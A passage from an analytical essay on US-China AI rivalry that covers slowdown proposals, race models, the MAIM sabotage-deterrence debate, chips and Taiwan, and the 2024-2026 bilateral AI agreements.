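- On electricity, industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.
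- On data, Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and large platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting theirs. Laboratories in both countries therefore pretrain on much the same internet. SemiAnalysis also estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, so raw text matters less than it did.

Her case is convincing for a slowdown of a year or so, because none of these advantages could produce many more good chips in that time. It is weaker for a longer slowdown, because cheap electricity will matter far more if Chinese factories solve their memory shortage. Her comparison of electricity per person is also beside the point, since a data centre needs spare local capacity regardless of population.

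Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also determine a country's strength. If Bauschard is right, being five months behind China on benchmarks would be uncomfortable but bearable, and Washington could risk a longer delay. Amodei's best answer is that a country that reached recursive self-improvement five months earlier might keep pulling away.

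### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that when governments treat every month as decisive, each removes safety rules because the other might get ahead, and both end up less safe. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". One of his examples is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, which did not become law.

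Abiri argues that deregulation does not produce a lasting lead, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages depend on the test, and American systems are still months ahead. But Abiri's point holds for individual advances. Chinese developers have usually matched each one in about half a year, so a government that permanently abolishes a safeguard gains only a temporary advantage.

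He also argues that rules slow companies less than they claim, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. His stronger argument is that, without safeguards, capable models can create security risks by helping foreign propagandists and people trying to make biological weapons, whichever country built the models.

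Amodei would agree with most of this, and he wants more regulation. But he treats a lead over China as a condition for caution, while Abiri thinks caution is worth having whether or not the lead lasts.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams that cut safety to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

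A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

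The result is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays out of the race as long as the second amount is at least as large, which requires

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if that is 1 or more. The formula supports Amodei's argument, because safety rises with the lead, but it also supports the main objection, because safety falls with enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If controls raise the lead to 0.6 but also raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6 and the risk doubles to 40%.

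Knowledge can make things worse. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, chooses s = μ ÷ (en), or 1 if that is higher. A team that knows it is weak gambles instead, because it has little chance of winning carefully. A leader that knows its rival is close cuts its own precautions to stay in front. These are the risks of disaster with two teams, worked out from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

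| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, knowing less about capabilities never makes the race more dangerous, but adding competitors usually does. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the last row rises to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder. Embedded evaluators face this trade-off because they could reassure a rival about a company's precautions but might also reveal how close the company is to a breakthrough.

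Armstrong and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple. All the teams feel the same enmity, choose their safety level once, and know capabilities either exactly or not at all. The model has no chip controls or agreements. The follower learns nothing from the leader, so the model cannot show how copying would change the effects of a slowdown. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But Chinese laboratories have so far kept building after each American advance, and a careless developer in second place could also do great harm. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing cases, but they are not estimates of the actual chance of a disaster.

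### Racing as the danger, and Beijing's reply

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think racing is dangerous even for the country in front. The other side might still win, the race could make war more likely, and people could lose control of the systems they were hurrying to build. They describe a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind.

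The concept of arms-race stability is meant to describe this problem, which is harder with AI than with missiles. Governments can count missiles but measure the abilities of models poorly, so each may misjudge the other and build more as a precaution. One side may also fear that the other's next model will find its submarines or mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to find them, but the fear alone could speed up the building.

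A long American lead only partly solves this problem, because it reduces the pressure on American companies to hurry but gives China a stronger reason to. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. China's recent plans fit this view because they emphasize self-reliance in chips, but factories built for that purpose would also support a race to superintelligence if Beijing decided on one.

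The first Chinese response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the slowdown an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and preserve an American monopoly. This was not a formal answer, and the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI about two weeks after the essay appeared. But Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse the plan as Amodei wrote it. China would have to accept limits that kept it in second place while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump also refused, saying the United States could not risk losing its lead.

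In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently second. He would threaten to throttle China to get it to accept a deal that binds both countries. Under this approach, Washington could give up the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. Amodei wants to keep them during the negotiations, which leaves China with much less to gain by signing.

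Verification is another obstacle. Amodei uses the Cold War agreements that limited missiles as his model for a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside like one where a model is answering questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and it did not ban underground tests.

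The same article describes a newer two-player race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it, which is the situation Amodei fears. In the model, that situation ends when the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, not when its chip supply is cut. By the article's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing evidence with Beijing about AI incidents, although sharing it would barely reduce the American lead.

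## The threat of sabotage and the Taiwan question

A government that fears losing the AI race can try to catch up, negotiate a common limit, or use force. Writers on AI and security worry that such a government might attack its rival's AI projects, or that the contest over chips might make a war over Taiwan more likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing the danger of attacks on AI projects appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, by means ranging from covert interference to military strikes, and would carry out the threat if necessary. If each government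 knows this about the other, neither will try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before a rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme and say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation.

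Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the default regime the two countries are already in, and partly as something governments should maintain. They recommend agreed steps of escalation, talks about what each side would not tolerate, data centres far from cities, and inspections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs prediction and advice. In a comment beneath their essay, a defender of the paper concedes that it could have been clearer.

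The argument needs five things to be true, and each is harder to establish for AI than for nuclear weapons:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the stakes | Hiroshima and later tests showed the damage | Nobody has built superintelligence |
| Observation | Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch | Agencies must judge the progress of software inside companies |
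| Ability to carry out the threat | Submarines can strike back after an attack | An attack might only delay the project |
| A known red line | A nuclear attack | AI research with little or no human involvement |
| Control of escalation | The threat is to answer an attack | The threat is to begin one |

### Would a lead be decisive?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of AI better than any human scientist could invent weapons much faster than other states, and might make the others' nuclear forces useless. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, so they are worried even though the gap between the two countries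 is small today.

Wildeford and Delaney reply that progress may never jump in this way, that China could probably steal an American model, and that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to remain able to retaliate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, goes further, expecting superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait while people validated its discoveries and factories made its weapons. On this view, a rival would never face a single moment when it must act or submit.

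Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely counts as much as having the best model. If so, Beijing has little reason to risk a war over an American data centre today. But this would also weaken MAIM, because an American company has little to fear from a government that does not think the company's project is dangerous.

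Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct experience of it. That makes a preventive war less likely in the near term, but leaders could also recognise the danger late and all at once, when they have little time to think.

### Seeing the rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), lists four difficulties in watching a rival. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but those counts do not reveal better algorithms. Progress may come in bursts too fast for any reporting system. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. A spy who learns how close a project is to success may also learn how to copy it, so the rival has good reason to treat observation as theft.

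Arnold illustrates the first difficulty with DeepSeek's R1. R1 surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although DeepSeek had published a detailed report on its underlying model a month earlier.

A government relying on this surveillance could miss a real breakthrough, or it could see chips arriving for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that its rival was making a bid for superintelligence. If real bids were rare, even a good warning system could produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that the rival is making a decisive bid, that the system detects 90% of such bids, and that it gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years. The chance of a true alarm that year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two in three alarms would be false.

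Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They also think governments could demand inspections and would have time to respond, because under most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

David Abecassis argues that that last step is circular. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, he points out that a government needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but other states would then have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail. The objection is strong against inspections won by threats, but weaker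 if both governments want inspections, for example because both fear losing control of their own systems.

### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja offer one fairly specific red line, a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. A government could recognise that situation, but the approach to it is gradual. Amodei says AI already does much of the work of building new models at American companies, and that share can rise a little each month without anyone crossing an obvious line. MIRI compares this with "salami slicing", in which a state takes a series of small steps, none big enough to justify a war.

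Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. They note that American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. They also compare a vague red line to the word "reasonable" in law, which restrains people without a definition.

The power grid comparison shows that a vague line can deter an act only when the act is plainly hostile. A country knows when it is attacking a power grid, but a company that automates another tenth of its research thinks it is doing business. The legal comparison is even weaker, because it relies on a court to decide afterwards what "reasonable" meant, and two nuclear powers have no such court.

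MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. But that line would forbid much of what American cloud companies already do, so Washington would be far less likely to accept it.

### How much an attack would achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can disrupt today's AI projects, because data centres are large and expensive, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of chips depends on a few firms. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier argued that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible, because a state might be able to damage one project but not to end a national industry.

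MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI rather than prevent it. Abecassis has watched players of two tabletop exercises repeatedly sabotage each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed progress but has not yet stopped it in any game he has seen. He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game do not risk a real war.

A delay might be enough, though. If China trails by six and a half months, one attack that set the leading American developers back by that much would close the gap. The attacker would only have to keep the other side from being alone in having superintelligence, not prevent it for ever. This makes MAIM more plausible as a way to keep two rivals level than as a way to stop both of them.

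Both sides would then have a strong reason to protect their projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues want them to limit that protection. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines this kind of regime as one of several possible futures, security has to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough to let in a rival government. A company would have trouble aiming for that level. It would also be odd for the American government, which asks its laboratories to guard their models against Chinese copying, to ask them to stay open to Chinese sabotage.

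### Why protection could tempt a rival to strike

Whether protecting AI projects would make a crisis safer depends on when the protection arrives, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 100 units, and attacking the rival's project as a loss of 20 because of the risk of war. The government thinks there is a 50% chance that the project will lead to dominance. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and another year of spying would show whether the danger is real.

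If the government attacks now, it avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 and loses 20 by attacking, so it gains 5. If it waits a year, half the time it learns that there is no danger and does nothing. Otherwise it attacks, avoids an expected loss of 50 and loses 20, so it gains 30. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the government waits.

Now suppose the rival is moving its project to a protected site, and that in a year an attack will have only a one in ten chance of succeeding. An attack then would avoid an expected loss of 10 but cause a loss of 20, so the government would never launch it, and waiting is worth nothing. Attacking now gains 5, so a government that would otherwise have waited attacks now, even though it has no new evidence about the danger. If the project had been protected from the beginning, an attack would have avoided an expected loss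 of only 5, and the government would never have had a reason to attack.

| Rival's project | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays vulnerable | 5 | 15 | Wait |
| Protected within a year | 5 | 0 | Attack now |
| Already protected | −15 | 0 | Do not attack |

The table partly supports both camps. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that hardening a project will look like a drastic escalation, and the middle row shows how it could provoke an attack. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, defend and duplicate its AI facilities, and the last row shows why that would help in the long run. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", pairs this protection with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience,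 modeled on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

The safest course would be to protect AI projects early, before either side thinks the other is close to dominance. There would be time for that if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, but not if recursive self-improvement is sudden. Partial protection can also backfire. Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became immune to covert interference, only the threat of missiles would remain. A state trying to stop a rival's project would then have no less dangerous option to try first.

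### Keeping a strike from becoming a war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a MAIM threat. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that fear by promising massive retaliation and hiding its progress, though Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky. Hatz describes a similar idea by Seth Baum and colleagues, who suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. This would reverse MAIM, because the threats would deter attacks on data centres.

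Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would escalate gradually, starting with mild measures that give the other side a chance to back down. A rival that pressed on anyway would at least have revealed its intentions. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so disrupting it is self-defence.

An escalation ladder works only if both sides agree on how serious each step is. If an interference campaign meant as a warning damaged a data centre that also served hospitals, the attacked government would judge it by the damage. The Iranian comparison doesn't help much here either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

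Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They cite another RAND study that is also sceptical, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

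MAD provided crisis stability because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" by making the first strike the foundation of the system, and he and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates this instability anyway and that rules would reduce it. They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage does not remove the temptation, but their proposal asks governments to stay ready to carry it out.

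Experts also disagree about whether faster AI development is dangerous. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that it could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner, while Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Kreps's argument depends on the two countries reaching powerful AI at about the same time, because if one got there clearly first, the other would learn that it had lost.

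The strongest point in MAIM's favour may be that a period of mutual threat could produce the agreements that goodwill has not. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. AI might follow the same pattern, but the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed that treaty.

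### What Chinese strategic thought implies for MAIM

Deterrence requires both sides to understand the threat in the same way, and China's nuclear tradition fits MAIM poorly. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China did not need an assured ability to retaliate, as long as an attacker could never be sure of destroying every Chinese missile. China achieved this largely by hiding how many missiles it had and where they were. Under MAIM, Beijing would instead have to keep its most valuable AI projects visible and vulnerable.

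Wu's argument also applies to a country considering sabotage. An American president who could not be sure of finding every Chinese AI project might hold back for the same reason. Secrecy would then protect China in a crisis, but it would also make false alarms in Washington more common.

Li Bin of Tsinghua University explained in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) that Chinese experts worry less about a particular enemy's plan to attack than about falling behind in technology, which they think leaves a country open to coercion. On this view, the natural response to an American lead is to catch up. China's spending on chips and its open models fit that response much better than preparations for sabotage do.

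Chinese doctrine still leaves room for striking early. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science, says that the armed forces attack only after the enemy has attacked. But it distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one, so a violation of China's sovereignty could count as the enemy's first shot before any fighting. This distinction was written with Taiwan in mind. It is unknown whether Beijing would ever treat a foreign AI project the same way. That would be a large extension of the doctrine, which concerns territory that China claims as its own.

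### How chips could affect a war over Taiwan

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and the United States sells the island arms without saying whether it would fight to defend it. TSMC's dominance in advanced chips has given both governments another reason to care about who controls the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, because the island makes so many of the advanced chips.

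We can test that claim by estimating what China would gain in the race if the plants stopped. ChinaTalk estimates American computing power at more than 30 million H100 equivalents in October 2026 and that of China's own chips at around a million. Halting TSMC would stop most new American supply but leave the installed chips running. If Huawei kept adding about 0.9 million a year, its estimated output for 2026, China would have about ten million after ten years. Huawei's output should grow and American chips will wear out, so China would catch up sooner than this rate implies, but a war over Taiwan would still be a slow way to do it.

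This calculation weakens the idea that Beijing would attack to get ahead in AI. But a government that fears being left permanently behind might still attack, because freezing the American total at 30 million would be better for China than letting it double every year or so.

#### The plants as a shield

Taiwanese leaders have described the chip industry as a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in 2001. If the plants stopped, Chinese factories would lose components and the world economy would suffer, so Beijing should hesitate to attack and Washington should want to help defend Taiwan.

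The published estimates of the cost are enormous. Bloomberg Economics calculated in January 2024 how much output each economy would lose in the first year:

| | Invasion | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | about 10% | 5% |

In either case, China would lose a share of its economy two and a half times as large as the United States would. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. About $1.6 trillion of that was the yearly revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Few of those companies make AI systems, and most of the revenue comes from phones, computers, cars and other goods.

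These losses are large enough to restrain any government that weighs them carefully, but they do not prove that the restraint would hold. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite warnings of severe sanctions, and European countries went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with one another.

Some writers think the plants could also attract an attack. Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government-linked institute in Beijing, said in a speech in May 2022 that if the West sanctioned China as it had sanctioned Russia, China must recover Taiwan and "seize" TSMC. Chen was speaking for herself, though the remark is often quoted as if it were policy.

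Seizing TSMC's plants would gain China very little. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control it by force, because its factories need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris had proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself. Taiwan's defence minister rejected such ideas in 2023. If Liu is right, Taiwan does not need to make the threat.

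#### What the export controls change

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued in 2025 that the American controls weaken the shield. He reasoned that if Chinese companies cannot buy advanced chips made in Taiwan, they would lose nothing if the plants stopped, while American companies would lose almost everything. He would let China buy the chips and restrict chipmaking machines instead.

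Customers in China provided 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 11% in 2024. TSMC grew so fast that its revenue from them still rose, from $6.9 billion to about $9.9 billion. Chinese firms may still have TSMC make ordinary chips, including those in phones and cars, but not the best AI chips. The export controls have therefore reduced China's dependence on TSMC for AI chips, where competition is sharpest, but left most of it in place for other chips.

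Thompson is right about the direction of the effect, but it looks small beside Beijing's other costs. Bloomberg's 16.7% estimate includes lost trade with the West and a financial shock, neither of which depends on access to AI chips. Beijing is also reducing its dependence on TSMC as SMIC and other Chinese foundries take over production of older chips. If that continues, the cost of losing TSMC will fall through the 2030s even if Washington drops every control.

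#### Moving production to Arizona

People in Taiwan worry that the United States will care less about the island once TSMC makes enough chips in America. In August 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then running for president, said he would defend Taiwan until the United States had secured its own supply of semiconductors, which he expected by 2028, and would then reconsider. Howard Lutnick made nearly the opposite argument in September 2025, saying that if Taiwan made 95% of the chips, the United States could not get enough of them to protect the island. He proposed an even split.

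Lutnick's point is sound for a long war, in which American forces would need replacement weapons and the chips inside them. Ramaswamy's remark is about whether to fight at all. If both are right, the move to Arizona would make American forces better able to defend Taiwan but make some American voters less willing to defend it.

The effect will be slow in either case, because Taiwan will keep making most of TSMC's most advanced chips. American interest in Taiwan also predates its dominance in advanced chips. In 1996, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups there. TSMC was nine years old, and American companies still made most of their own advanced chips.

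Beijing has criticised the Arizona investment but has not suggested that it makes force more or less likely. In 2025, China's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taiwan's governing party of giving the chip industry away to win American favour.

#### Politics before chips

China's official explanations of why it might use force against Taiwan do not mention semiconductors. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events bring secession about, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. Beijing refused to renounce force in a government white paper in August 2022 and again in Xi's report to the Communist Party congress that October. The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1958 took place decades before Taiwan had a chip industry.

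Chinese scholars who discuss the timing also write mostly about politics and military strength. Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in January 2022 that China was likely to move towards armed unification by 2027, the centenary of its armed forces. Zhou Bo, a retired colonel now at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing will be patient as long as it believes peaceful unification is still possible. They disagree about how long Beijing will wait, but neither bases his argument on who controls TSMC.

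In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known public series of war games on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The scenario was set in 2026, and players ran it 24 times. Taiwan stayed autonomous in most of the games, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. China won when Taiwan fought alone. A successful defence depended mainly on Taiwanese troops resisting, American aircraft being able to use bases in Japan, and the United States joining the fighting quickly.

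Chips could therefore matter most by influencing whether the United States decides to fight. In nearly every game, the players assumed it would. CSIS and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another series, published in December 2024, in which the players could use nuclear weapons. The Chinese side was under the most pressure to use them when its invasion was failing, so a defender who wants to keep a crisis stable has to leave Beijing a way to stop fighting.

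A blockade would affect AI sooner than an invasion fleet would. In 26 war games of a blockade that CSIS published in July 2025, Taiwan's natural gas, which produces nearly half of its electricity, lasted about ten days without new deliveries. Chip plants cannot run without steady power. Beijing might order a blockade for purely political reasons, perhaps after an election in Taipei, and still cut off most of America's new AI chips within weeks.

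Officials in Washington who accepted the logic of MAIM might then see the blockade as an attack on American AI and respond to it as one. Beijing could likewise mistake American steps to protect the chip supply for support of Taiwanese independence. An emergency channel for AI incidents would not resolve either misunderstanding, because the officials using it would be discussing software while naval commanders dealt with the ships.

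## The talks: from the 2024 nuclear statement to the 2026 AI incident channel

The main result of two and a half years of AI talks between the two governments is an emergency channel that might fail in a Taiwan crisis. Their officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Discussing safety tests requires engineers on both sides, and bargaining requires officials with similar authority.

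Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment.

### What the nuclear statement covers

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. A future commander might receive an AI system's summary of radar, satellite images and intercepted messages, with no time to check any of it. The commander would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but the AI's summary would largely determine it.

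Two months before Lima, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document in Seoul with broader wording, which called for human control over actions critical to informing nuclear decisions as well as to carrying them out. China attended the conference but did not endorse the document, so the Lima wording was probably as far as Beijing was willing to go.

Neither leader gave up much in the 2024 statement, since few heads of government would want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments cannot check each other's compliance, because outsiders cannot see which software advises the officers in a missile silo. The statement matters mainly because China had not previously joined the United States in committing to human control of that decision.

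### The September 2026 agreement

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 seems to have produced no specific agreement on AI. Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments.

Those talks began in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel. Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel a few days later.

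The two governments' accounts agree on the main points and differ on several others:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (May 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| A regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
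| Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (September 2026) | Yes | Text says "AI" |
| The dialogue will cover tests of models before release | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Not in the public summary |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's television interview | Not in the published account |
| An action plan for strategic stability (November 2026) | No account published at the time | Yes |

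The governments also disagree about where the dialogue might lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China will also talk to Washington directly. This disagreement need not stop the two governments from running an incident channel, but it would matter if they tried to turn the arrangement into rules for other countries.

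The dialogue was due to meet again in November. United Daily News reported that the two sides had agreed to meet on the 27th and were preparing the meeting within the trade consultations. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that it took place.

### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV reports that the Chinese account also includes a promise of more cooperation on AI.

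A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

A rule requiring human control over any military decision would be much stricter than one covering only the launch of major operations. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself because a sailor would react too slowly. The broader rule would forbid that mode, but the narrower one would not. The narrower rule would also let a general approve an offensive and leave drones to choose the targets. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the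 United States could probably accept the narrower rule without changing anything.

VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. There is also reason not to rely on an American account alone. In May the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but the published version mentions neither weapons nor armed forces.

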